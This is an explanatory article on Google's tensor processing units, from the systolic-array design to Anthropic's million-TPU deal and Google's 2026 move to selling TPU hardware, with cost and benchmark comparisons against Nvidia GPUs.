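# Google's sale of TPUs to outside AI developers and Anthropic's million-TPU deal

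## What a TPU is and how Google used it until September 2025

A tensor processing unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designed for the calculations inside AI models. Google has run its own services on TPUs since 2015 and has rented them to cloud customers since 2018, but for a decade it did not sell the hardware. Most other AI developers bought or rented graphics processing units (GPUs), which are more general parallel processors, from Nvidia. In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to take up to one million TPUs, and during 2026 Google began supplying the hardware for data centers outside its own cloud.

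### Matrix multiplication and the systolic array

Google's engineers described their first TPU in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), published two years after they installed the chip. The paper also describes the basic unit of a neural network, the artificial neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training a model means finding good weights. The neurons in a layer share the same inputs, so their weights form a table, or matrix, with one column per neuron, and computing the layer means multiplying the inputs by that matrix. When a computer handles many sets of inputs at once, the inputs form a matrix too.

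Large language models follow this pattern at enormous scale. They are stacks of near-identical transformer blocks, and *Compression Trinity* (2026), a study of ways to shrink such models, reports that matrix multiplications account for the vast majority of a block's calculations and weights. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, takes one multiplication per layer. A training step takes three, one to compute the layer's output and two to compute corrections. According to *FIGFLEX* (2026), a proposal for a specialized chip, these multiplications take up 71 to 85% of the time that Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, needs for a request on a recent Nvidia GPU.

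Fetching the numbers can take as long as multiplying them. In one layer of an older language model, BERT, matrix operations made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time, according to *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020). A chip for this job therefore needs many multipliers and a fast way to supply them with numbers.

Matrix multiplication involves far more arithmetic per byte of data than almost any other algorithm, according to *How to Scale Your Model*, an online textbook from Google DeepMind (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications but only two million input numbers, so each number is used in a thousand products. A processor loses this advantage if it goes back to memory for every product.

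The TPU uses a systolic array, a design that dates back to at least 1980. The array is a grid of cells. Each cell holds one weight and can multiply two numbers and add a third. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right each clock cycle, while running totals move down.

In a layer with two neurons, the first might have the weights 5 and 7, and the second 6 and 8. The top row of the grid then holds 5 and 6, and the bottom row holds 7 and 8. If the inputs are (1, 2) and (3, 4), their first numbers, 1 and then 3, go into the top row. Their second numbers, 2 and then 4, go into the bottom row one tick later, just as the totals from the top row arrive.

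| Tick | Top left (5) | Top right (6) | Bottom left (7) | Bottom right (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 2×7 + 5 = 19 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 4×7 + 15 = 43 | 2×8 + 6 = 22 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 4×8 + 18 = 50 |

The finished results leave from the bottom row, 19 and 22 for the first input and 43 and 50 for the second. The chip did eight multiplications with eight fetches, one for each of the four weights and four input values. A processor that fetched both factors for every multiplication would have made sixteen fetches, plus others to store and reload the partial sums.

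The saving is small at this size, but in a 256 by 256 grid each input feeds 256 multiplications as it crosses. The idle cells matter less in the larger grid, because a long stream of inputs fills it once and then keeps it full. The design also saves electricity, since reading a large on-chip memory uses much more power than arithmetic.

### The first chip

Google began discussing special chips for its data centers in 2006 but concluded that spare capacity on ordinary servers could do the work almost for free. That changed in 2013, when Google projected that it would have to double its data centers to run speech recognition if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Jouppi and colleagues recount that the company then set out to get ten times the performance of GPUs for the same money, and designed, built and installed a new chip in 15 months. The chip only ran inference, and Google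 kept buying GPUs for training.

The chip's array had 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit whole numbers. These numbers are usually precise enough for inference, and multiplying them takes much less chip area and energy than multiplying the floating-point numbers common in training. At 700 million clock cycles a second, the array could perform about 92 trillion operations a second, counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation. Control circuits covered 2% of the chip, a far smaller share than in a general processor.

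The engineers compared the TPU with an Nvidia K80 GPU and an Intel Haswell server processor on six applications that represented 95% of Google's inference load. On an average weighted by actual use, the TPU was about 15 times as fast as the GPU and 29 times as fast as the Intel chip. Its performance per watt was 25 to 29 times the GPU's, excluding the host server's power use. Response-time limits explain part of the gap. One application had to respond within 7 milliseconds 99% of the time, and under that limit the GPU reached 37% of its top speed and the TPU 80%.

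Google took these measurements on its own chip with its own programs, and the results varied widely around the averages. The TPU was 60 times as fast as the GPU on one application and no faster on another. Four of the six applications spent much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, and on those the chip ran at between 2.8 and 12.3 trillion operations a second, out of a peak of 92 trillion. Better GPUs also soon succeeded the K80. The results therefore show that the design suited Google's needs in 2015, but they don't show how later TPUs compare with later GPUs.

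### TPUs and GPUs compared

The two kinds of chip have since grown more alike. Later TPUs train models as well as run them, and Nvidia has built matrix units into its GPUs. On the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, those units can do 990 trillion operations a second, compared with 66 trillion for the general-purpose circuits, according to *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of the DeepMind textbook. The remaining difference is how each company divides up the chip. An H100 has 132 small processors, each able to work on a separate task, while a TPU v5p, from Google's fifth generation, has two large ones. The textbook, written by people who worked at Google, calls TPUs cheap and predictable when used as intended but concedes that GPUs more often "just work" on something new.

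Large arrays waste capacity when the matrices do not fit them. Google moved from arrays of 128 by 128 multipliers to 256 by 256 with its sixth generation, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. Attention, the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another, often works on slices 128 or 64 numbers wide. Google's software pads the empty columns, so the multipliers there do useless work. SemiAnalysis calculates in its glossary entry *Matrix Multiply Unit* that these multiplications can use at most half of the array's capacity at a width of 128 and a quarter at a width of 64. GPUs work in smaller tiles and lose almost nothing on the same shapes. A developer who wants good value from TPUs may therefore have to choose a model's dimensions to suit the chip.

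TPUs and GPUs differ more in how the chips are linked. The largest models need thousands of chips working together. Google wires each TPU directly to its four or six nearest neighbors, depending on the version, and joins the ends of every row. Each chip needs the same number of cables however many chips there are, so a Pod, a group of TPUs that works as one machine, can be very large. A Pod has 8,960 chips for the TPU v5p and up to 9,216 for Ironwood, the seventh generation. Nvidia connects GPUs through switches, so any chip in a group can reach any other in one hop, but the groups are small. The usual H100 server joins 8 GPUs, and a rack of the later GB200 system joins 72. Traffic between groups runs over a slower network.

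Google's layout has its own drawbacks. A message between distant TPUs has to pass through every chip on the way, up to 24 hops in a Pod of 16 by 16 by 16, so programmers have to use regular communication patterns. *TPUv7*, an analysis by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that jobs also rarely fill a whole Pod because larger groups suffer more failures. Optical switches let Google regroup the racks and route around a fault.

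Software mattered more to most customers than any of this. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, or with libraries built on top of it. For TPUs, Google offers JAX, a library for the Python language, and XLA, a compiler that translates the program into instructions for the chip. A TPU follows a single thread of control, so XLA has to schedule the memory loads and multiplications in advance. It can also divide a program among many chips. *How to Think About TPUs*, another chapter of the textbook, describes GPUs as more complicated to program than TPUs.

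Developers stayed with Nvidia mostly because of existing code. Much of the open-source software for training and running models supported CUDA first and other chips later or badly. A company that switched had to rewrite its hand-tuned routines, retrain its engineers and find new bugs before it saved any money. Google made switching harder. Patel and colleagues found in November 2025 that its TPU compiler was still closed and poorly documented, so outside users could not trace errors in their programs, while Google's own teams had excellent internal tools. Because few outsiders used TPUs, few wrote software for them. Some teams at Meta tried TPUs from 2020 to 2023, using an awkward adapter for the PyTorch library, and Meta then canceled the contracts.

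A large laboratory with its own compiler specialists could overcome these obstacles, and Anthropic had hired such people from Google, but most smaller firms could not. *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say 'No' to TPUs Amid Google's Push* (Gardizy, 2026) reports a Nebius executive's account that the few customers who asked about TPUs were often former Google employees. Nebius is a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, so it has a financial interest in the matter.

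### Who makes TPUs, and who used them

Google designs TPUs with Broadcom, an American chip company that turns the design into a finished product and supplies it to Google. TSMC of Taiwan, which also makes Nvidia's chips, manufactures them. Google and Broadcom have worked together for more than a decade, according to *Google is now a glorified venture-capital fund* (2026). Broadcom takes a high margin on the chip, but Patel and colleagues estimate that Nvidia takes a higher one, charging about four times its costs for the GPU and for the processors, switches and cables around it. Google saves money by having its own chip largely because it avoids Nvidia's markup.

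Renting out TPUs remained a sideline for Google after 2018, and Anthropic became one of the more important customers. Anthropic (2023) announced in February 2023 that it had chosen Google Cloud and would train and run its models on Google's GPU and TPU clusters. In November, Google Cloud's *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic* (2023) named Anthropic among the first companies to use the TPU v5e at scale, to serve Claude.

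Google was also investing in Anthropic during this period. In January 2025, THE Journal relayed a report that Google was adding more than $1 billion to an earlier $2 billion investment, which had come with a large cloud contract (*Google Reportedly Investing $1 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic*, 2025). Two months later, Data Center Dynamics reported from court filings that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could not own more than 15%, and had no votes, board seat or board observer. Google was also due to lend Anthropic another $750 million that September, as debt convertible into shares. Patel and colleagues think Google accepted the limits on its stake to get TPUs used outside the company. Antitrust pressure may explain them equally well, since the US Justice Department had for a time proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic did not depend on Google alone, since Amazon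 was also a large investor and supplied its own chip, Trainium.

In June 2025, *Google Convinces OpenAI to Use TPU Chips in Win Against Nvidia* (Gardizy and Liu, 2025) reported that OpenAI had begun renting TPUs to run ChatGPT. *OpenAI turns to Google's AI chips to power its products, source says* (Babu and Cai, 2025) reported the same from its own source and repeated the first report's claim that Google was withholding its most powerful TPUs from OpenAI, a competitor. Two days later, OpenAI said in a statement carried by GDN Online that it was only testing some TPUs and had no plans to use them at scale. The denial seems to have been accurate, at least about scale, because SemiAnalysis still described OpenAI in November as not having deployed any TPUs.

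In early September, reports emerged that Google wanted to put its chips in other companies' data centers. According to TrendForce's *Google Reportedly Courts Smaller CSPs to Host TPUs, Taking Aim at NVIDIA* (2025), Google had approached smaller cloud companies that mainly rented out Nvidia GPUs. One of them, Fluidstack of London, had agreed to install TPUs in a New York data center. Mukherjee (2025), writing in the Business Standard, named CoreWeave and Crusoe among the others and mentioned billions of dollars in financial backing. Gardizy later wrote that the talks with those two largely came to nothing. Nvidia was the main supplier of many such companies and often a shareholder, so they had little reason to annoy Nvidia for a chip that few of their customers wanted. Fluidstack was a newcomer, and Google agreed to step in if Fluidstack could not pay its data center rent.

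Renting out TPUs had suited Google until then. Its engineers could keep the unfamiliar hardware running for cloud customers, who were likely to buy storage and other services too. Google could also decide which chips a competitor got. Buyers running TPUs in their own data centers would have needed open software and good documentation, but the TPU teams had spent years serving colleagues within Google instead.

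By 2025 Google had more reason to sell TPUs for use in other companies' data centers, partly because of electricity. Google could not install TPUs as fast as it wanted, and Patel and colleagues identify power as the main bottleneck, made worse by contract procedures that could take three years for a new data center supplier. TPUs in another company's data center would use that company's grid connection. Sales would also bring Google some of the money that was going to Nvidia, spread the cost of each new design over more chips, and give outside programmers a reason to improve the software. However, the most likely buyers competed with Google's Gemini models. This was less of a concern with Anthropic than with OpenAI, because Google owned a seventh of Anthropic.

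## The October 2025 agreement with Anthropic

On October 23, 2025, Anthropic announced plans to use up to one million TPUs, an expansion it valued at "tens of billions of dollars." It expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. Companies measure AI data centers by the electric power they can draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic said it needed the chips to keep up with demand. It had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number of accounts worth over $100,000 a year had grown almost sevenfold in twelve months.

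In a press release the same day, Google Cloud (2025) said Anthropic had chosen TPUs for their price-performance and efficiency, and because of its experience with them. That experience mattered because Anthropic had already done the software work that discouraged smaller developers from using TPUs.

Anthropic still called Amazon its "primary training partner and cloud provider" after the deal with Google, and said it would keep using three kinds of chip: Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. Amazon and Anthropic were working on Project Rainier, a cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips in several US data centers.

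"Up to one million" sets a maximum but no minimum. Google promised only that Anthropic "will have access to" the chips, and its release included the usual legal warning that the events it anticipated might not happen. The companies did not disclose a minimum commitment, a price per chip, the length of the contract or a schedule beyond 2026. They named Ironwood, the newest TPU, as part of Google's range but did not say how many of the million chips would be Ironwoods. Neither company mentioned Broadcom, and both presented the deal as an expansion of Anthropic's use of Google's cloud, so most readers would have assumed that Anthropic was renting all of the chips from Google.

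### Chips bought and chips rented

In late November, Patel and colleagues reported a different structure, in which Broadcom would sell the first 400,000 Ironwoods directly to Anthropic, in finished racks worth about $10 billion, and Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 through Google Cloud. The purchased chips would go into data centers outside Google's cloud. Fluidstack, a London cloud company that had agreed earlier that year to host TPUs, would install, test and repair the machines. TeraWulf and Cipher Mining would supply the buildings. Both were cryptocurrency miners that already had large connections to the power grid, which most data center builders were still waiting for.

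In September, Broadcom told investors that an unnamed new customer had placed a $10 billion order. On the December earnings call, its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the order was "to sell the latest TPU Ironwood racks to Anthropic", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Custom AI processors mean Broadcom printed money in Q4*. He added that Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion worth for delivery in late 2026. Broadcom had booked the first order in its third fiscal quarter, which ended in early August, so Anthropic had committed to buying TPUs more than two months before it announced the deal in October.

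The second order makes the split between directly supplied and rented chips uncertain. If Anthropic paid the same price per chip both times, $21 billion would buy about 840,000 Ironwoods. In that case, either the directly supplied part had grown to more than twice the size SemiAnalysis reported and the rented part had shrunk, or Anthropic was on its way to well over a million chips. In 2026 Broadcom spoke of supplying Anthropic with a gigawatt, which also suggests a larger direct part, because 400,000 Ironwoods would draw less than half of that.

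The deal also changed from a purchase to a lease. In June 2026, Broadcom and a group of investors set up a company that borrows money to buy the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The racks are still outside Google's cloud.

The rented part has no official price. Patel and colleagues estimate it at $42 billion, which would account for most of the $49 billion increase in Google Cloud's backlog in the third quarter of 2025. The backlog is contracted revenue that Google has not yet earned. The same analysts estimate Anthropic's rent at $1.60 per chip per hour. At that rate, renting 600,000 chips continuously would cost $8.4 billion a year, or $42 billion over five years. Neither company has confirmed the $42 billion estimate, and the backlog increase could include other customers' contracts.

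On these figures, Anthropic would pay $70,000 to rent a chip for five years and $25,000 to buy one. The rent also covers the building, electricity, cooling, staff, Google's cost of capital, and Google's profit. For the chips it buys, Anthropic has to pay for most of this separately, through Fluidstack.

### Ironwood and the price of a gigawatt

Ironwood came much closer to Nvidia's best chips than earlier TPUs had. Google gives its peak speed as 4,614 trillion operations a second on 8-bit floating-point numbers, about 50 times the peak of the first TPU. Each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory and can read about 7.4 terabytes from it per second. Patel and colleagues put its speed and memory bandwidth roughly 10% below those of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 system, with equal memory capacity. However, Ironwood reached general availability about a year after that generation of Nvidia chips, and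 the chips in the newer GB300 system have 288 gigabytes of memory each.

Four Ironwood chips sit on a board and 64 in a liquid-cooled rack. At $10 billion for 400,000 chips, a rack costs about $1.6 million. A full Pod has 144 racks, or 9,216 chips, so a million chips would fill about 108 Pods. Google has said a Pod draws nearly 10 megawatts, or a little over a kilowatt per chip, including supporting equipment. A million chips would need about 1.1 gigawatts, in line with the "well over a gigawatt" in the announcement.

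At the time, TechInformed cited industry estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing capacity cost about $50 billion. Press reports attributed roughly $35 billion of that to chips and the rest to buildings, power equipment and cooling. A gigawatt is enough for about 920,000 Ironwoods. At $25,000 each, they would cost about $23 billion, roughly a third less than the usual $35 billion estimate for chips.

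The 2026 financing makes that saving look less certain. Investors lent $34.5 billion for "more than 1 GW" of Ironwood systems, according to Epoch AI, and Quartz (2026) reports that the leasing company also put in some equity. The debt is close to the general estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt and far above the $21 billion in orders that Tan announced. The larger sum may cover network equipment, additional racks or higher memory prices, but the companies have not published a breakdown. The estimate of $25,000 per chip therefore depends on SemiAnalysis's count of 400,000 chips in the first order, and the real price may be higher.

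### Why TPUs looked cheaper

SemiAnalysis compared the chips by total cost of ownership, the lifetime cost of buying, powering, housing and financing a chip. It found that an Ironwood costs Google about 44% less than a chip in a GB200 server, because Broadcom's margin is smaller than Nvidia's.

An outside customer also pays Google's margin, which reduces the saving to about 30%. If the Nvidia chip costs $100 to own and run, the TPU costs Google $56, and Google can charge $70 for it, a margin of $14, or a quarter of its own costs. SemiAnalysis calculates that this is more profitable than most large contracts for renting out Nvidia GPUs, where the cloud company passes most of the money on to Nvidia. The analysts also think Anthropic got a better price than other customers should expect, because it ordered so many chips and could help Google improve the hardware and software.

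These percentages compare chip costs and leave out how much work each chip does. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Nvidia GPUs typically reach only about 30% of their peak speed in training, and a cheap chip that reached only 10% would be a bad purchase.

Patel and colleagues assume that Anthropic can reach 40% on TPUs. One reason is that the advertised peaks of GPUs are too high. A chip lowers its clock speed when it draws too much power, but Nvidia and AMD calculate the peak from the highest speed the chip can reach, even briefly. In tests designed to push GPUs as hard as possible, Nvidia's H100 generation reached about 80% of its advertised peak, the GB200 generation 70 to 80%, and AMD's MI300 chips 50 to 70%. Google had mostly built TPUs for itself, so it had less reason to exaggerate. The other reason is that Anthropic's compiler specialists can write low-level routines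 for the company's own models.

A rent of $1.60 an hour is about 41% below SemiAnalysis's cost for a GB300, which puts that cost at about $2.71 an hour. Nvidia gives the chip's peak as about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The table compares the GB300 with an Ironwood at three levels of use.

| | GB300 at 30% | Ironwood at 40% | Ironwood at 30% | Ironwood at 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per chip-hour | $2.71 | $1.60 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
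| Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | 5,000 | 4,614 | 4,614 | 4,614 |
| Usable speed (trillion operations a second) | 1,500 | 1,846 | 1,384 | 877 |
| Hourly cost per 1,000 trillion usable | $1.81 | $0.87 | $1.16 | $1.83 |

SemiAnalysis's main estimate is that Anthropic, at 40% utilization, pays 52% less than it would on the GB300 for the same amount of training. If it only matched its GPU utilization on TPUs, it would still save 36%. The advantage disappears at about 19%, so Anthropic could use its TPUs much less efficiently than Nvidia chips and still break even. This makes the case for the deal fairly robust, as long as the estimated prices are right.

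The estimated prices are harder to check because SemiAnalysis sells its cost model to subscribers, and the $1.60 is its own estimate of a confidential price. The result also depends on the workload. A model repeatedly reads its weights from memory as it writes an answer, so memory often matters more than arithmetic. At the same prices, Ironwood's memory bandwidth costs about 36% less than the GB300's, but its memory capacity costs only about 11% less per gigabyte. A model that needs a lot of memory for long conversations would gain the least from the switch.

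A November 2025 test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found, by contrast, that the previous TPU generation delivered about a fifth of the performance per dollar of Nvidia GPUs. Patel and colleagues object that the test ran models on vLLM, an open-source program that had supported TPUs for only a couple of months. They also object that it used Google's list price of $2.70 an hour, which they say no major customer pays. Both objections seem fair for Anthropic, which has its own software and negotiated its own price. A small company that rented a few TPUs at the list price and ran vLLM on them would have gotten results much closer to the benchmark's.

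### How much of the capacity has arrived

Anthropic and Google promised to bring well over a gigawatt of computing capacity online in 2026. By early December 2026, Anthropic had received large numbers of Ironwood TPUs, but neither company had published how many gigawatts were running.

Most of the evidence comes from Broadcom and concerns the directly supplied racks. In March, Tan told investors that Broadcom was "off to a very good start" on one gigawatt for Anthropic, according to CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success*. He was probably talking about orders and production, because almost no sites were ready for the racks yet. When the financing closed in June, Apollo (2026), the investment firm that led it, expected installation at Fluidstack's sites to start mid-year. Epoch AI reported in August that installation had begun.

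Broadcom's September earnings call gave the clearest account. Tan said that Broadcom had delivered Ironwoods "in high volume" to both Anthropic and Google during the quarter that ended in early August, and that it would speed up shipments to Anthropic in the next quarter. The finance chief, Amie Thuener, described the one-gigawatt deployment as "already underway". StatementDog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, also shows that Tan still expected to deploy the whole gigawatt in 2026. Broadcom profits from these sales and so has an interest in sounding confident, but it would also face awkward questions from investors if the shipments did not appear in its revenue.

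The lenders' schedule looks slower. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion, or 70% of the total, by the summer of 2027. If payments keep pace with deliveries, a substantial part of the equipment will arrive in 2027 or later. This may be compatible with Broadcom's account, since Broadcom could be counting racks when they leave the factory and the financing covers somewhat more than a gigawatt. But the October 2025 promise was about capacity online, which does not include racks in transit or in unfinished buildings.

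The supply of buildings is another limit. Fluidstack has leased five sites for Anthropic with a total of 1.43 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, enough for about 1.3 million Ironwoods. The sites range from 168 megawatts at Abernathy to 430 megawatts at Meridian Arc, and the developers borrowed the money before they started to build. In October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic filed a registration statement called an S-1. In it, the company reported that its first dedicated data center had become operational during the year, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Anthropic named Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services but did not give the facility's size.

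TeraWulf is building the 378-megawatt Lake Mariner site in New York State and starts collecting rent from Fluidstack when it hands over a building. EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026) reports that leases for high-performance computing brought in about 83% of TeraWulf's $76 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TeraWulf has evidently finished some buildings, but its revenue does not show how many TPUs are running in them.

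Even less is public about the chips that Anthropic rents in Google's own data centers. Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that Google had already built a substantial facility for Anthropic, and Google could install chips there without waiting for Fluidstack's landlords. These TPUs may have brought the total above a gigawatt even if the Broadcom racks were late. In April 2026 the companies agreed on several more gigawatts from 2027 (Google Cloud, 2026). This suggests that Anthropic was satisfied with the chips it already had, but Google did not say how many of those were in use.

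## Google starts selling the hardware, and what it does to Nvidia

In April 2026 Google introduced its eighth generation of TPUs, and a week later it announced that it would supply TPUs for customers' own data centers. The new generation has separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i), while the previous generation, Ironwood, was used for both.

The 8t keeps the nearest-neighbor network of earlier TPUs, which suits the large, regular exchanges of data in training. In inference, chips exchange many small messages for every word of an answer, so delays add up. Google therefore gave the 8i a flatter network called Boardfly. In a group of about 1,000 chips, a message needs at most about 7 hops instead of 16, according to the SemiAnalysis report *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026). The 8i also has three times as much on-chip memory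 as the previous generation and, unlike Ironwood, has circuits for 4-bit numbers. These take up half the memory of 8-bit numbers but make a model's answers somewhat worse.

### The first sales

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that Google was selling TPUs because trading firms and some AI laboratories wanted them in their own buildings. He said selling more chips would also give Google economies of scale in its own computing. Alphabet added the hardware orders to Google Cloud's backlog, which nearly doubled in three months to $462 billion, although ordinary cloud contracts still made up most of it. The finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expected a small part of the hardware revenue to come in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027.

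Google began delivering TPUs to customers' data centers in the second quarter. Ashkenazi did not name the buyers, and revenue from the deliveries was still small (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Cloud revenue as a whole grew 82% that quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). The backlog reached $514 billion, and Alphabet was building an inventory of TPU systems to sell (Constellation Research, *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*).

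Press reports disagree about which sale was first. In October, Tom's Hardware reported in the headline of *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* that Google was selling TPUs to external customers for the first time, months after the deliveries that Ashkenazi had described. The earliest known direct sale is Anthropic's order for Ironwood racks, which it had placed with Broadcom by August 2025. Google made its own first deliveries to customers' data centers in the second quarter of 2026.

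### Three sales channels and three large buyers

In September 2026 Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told a Goldman Sachs conference that Google makes money from TPUs by renting them in its own cloud, selling complete systems for customers' data centers, and selling through a cloud computing joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, which reports the speech, lists Anthropic as a direct customer of Google, so Google's hardware sales may overlap with Broadcom's.

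When Google rents out a TPU, it pays for the building and electricity and earns the money back over years. When it sells a system, the buyer provides the building and power, and Google records the revenue around the time of shipment. Ashkenazi warned investors that hardware revenue would therefore fluctuate from quarter to quarter.

Kurian also said that Google offered 2.7 times better price-performance for training and 80% better for inference, and that this set it apart from other providers. In April, Pichai had given the same 80% figure for the TPU 8i relative to "the prior generation", which means Ironwood. The training figure is probably also a comparison with an earlier TPU, since Kurian later described the price-performance of both new chips that way. The figures show that Google's chips are improving quickly, but not how they compare with Nvidia's, though a listener could easily have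 taken them as that comparison.

Tom's Hardware reported that by October 2026 Meta was using TPUs in production to run AI models, after earlier giving up on them. Google was also courting smaller cloud companies again, including ones that had built their business around Nvidia, according to *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026).

On October 27, Oracle announced that it would offer the TPU 8t and 8i in its cloud from 2027. It will be the first major cloud company other than Google to do so, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Fluidstack, which agreed in 2025 to host TPUs, is much smaller. Oracle is reportedly buying the chips for large customers it shares with Google. Neither company has named them, but Parekh hints that OpenAI, one of Oracle's biggest cloud customers, is among them.

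The same week, The Information reported in *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* that OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs. The report relies on one unnamed person and gives no price or quantity. OpenAI and Google declined to comment, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社's *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026). OpenAI had played down a similar report in 2025, but this time there is some supporting evidence. Parekh points to an OpenAI job listing for an engineer to lead the work of making its best models train and run well on TPUs. OpenAI would probably not need such an engineer if it only wanted to test a few chips.

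### Alphabet's third quarter

Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet's revenue grew 25% to $127.58 billion, but its net income fell 24% to $26.47 billion, mainly because its shareholdings in other companies lost value.

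Alphabet did not report TPU sales separately. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Kurian called them "a meaningful contributor" to Cloud's growth and said Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers. He also said the strongest contributor was Google's ordinary cloud platform. Cloud revenue grew by $5.9 billion from the second quarter, when hardware sales were still small, to the third. If the cloud platform supplied most of that increase, direct TPU sales came to no more than a few billion dollars.

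Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley estimated in August that Google would sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027. He valued the 2027 sales at $84 billion, or about $26 billion a gigawatt. By comparison, Nvidia's data center sales were already running at more than $400 billion a year by the fall of 2026.

### Ironwood against Nvidia's Blackwell chips

The best evidence that TPUs could threaten Nvidia's position is a benchmark that Ibarra and colleagues published in September 2026. They compared Ironwood with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 and B300 chips. All three ran Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, using 8-bit numbers. Each request had about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 1,000 of output.

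A chip can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly, and serving more users at once makes each token cheaper. The test's result depends on this tradeoff, so the table gives three points along it. The costs in the third row are calculated from the speeds and hourly costs in the analysis.

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
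| Cost per million tokens at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Cost per million tokens at 20 tokens a second per user | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| Tokens a second per chip at 20 tokens a second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token at 20 tokens a second per user | 5.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

Ironwood's advantage comes mostly from its lower price. The published percentages imply that an Ironwood chip costs an outside buyer about $1.21 an hour, compared with $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood produced 5% more tokens than either Nvidia chip and, because of its lower hourly cost, 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. At 100 tokens a second, it produced about 14% fewer tokens than the B200 but was still 19% cheaper per token. At response times of around 30 seconds,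 the B200 was cheaper.

These hourly costs come from SemiAnalysis's own model, like those in its 2025 analysis of the Anthropic deal. A buyer who pays Google more than the model assumes would lose some or all of the advantage.

The conditions also favored Ironwood in two ways. Nvidia's chips are ahead when they run the model with 4-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis left this out of the main comparison because it lowers the quality of the answers, but some customers will accept that for a lower price. The test also used the same chips to process prompts and generate answers. Large operators often use separate groups of chips for these jobs, because processing a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic while generating an answer mostly takes memory bandwidth. Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 system delivered about 30% more per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times when it split the work this way. Google has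 long done the same for its Gemini models but had not finished the software for outside customers. Ibarra and colleagues expected Google to catch up within months.

Google's engineers put hundreds of hours into tuning the software for this one model. Such tuning can matter as much as the chip. In a test on a much smaller model, changing the size of the blocks in which the chip loads and processes data raised output by 49%. A customer with an unusual model and no TPU specialists would probably get worse results than those in the table. Still, TPUs had become far more competitive for outside users since Artificial Analysis tested the previous generation in November 2025.

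### PyTorch on TPUs

Much of the improvement came from new software. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a library that Meta created, but Google built its TPU software around JAX, so PyTorch models needed an adapter to run on TPUs. The serving program vLLM, for example, first used an adapter called PyTorch/XLA. It later used one that translated PyTorch operations into JAX, and the translation caused many problems.

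Google's replacement, TorchTPU, lets PyTorch treat a TPU much as it treats a GPU. A developer can move a model to the chip with a short command and run it one operation at a time to find errors. When the model works, Google's XLA compiler turns it into an efficient program. In October Google announced versions of vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving models, that use TorchTPU. Tom's Hardware reports that these versions run PyTorch models mostly without rewriting, and that Meta's production use of TPUs relies on the SGLang version.

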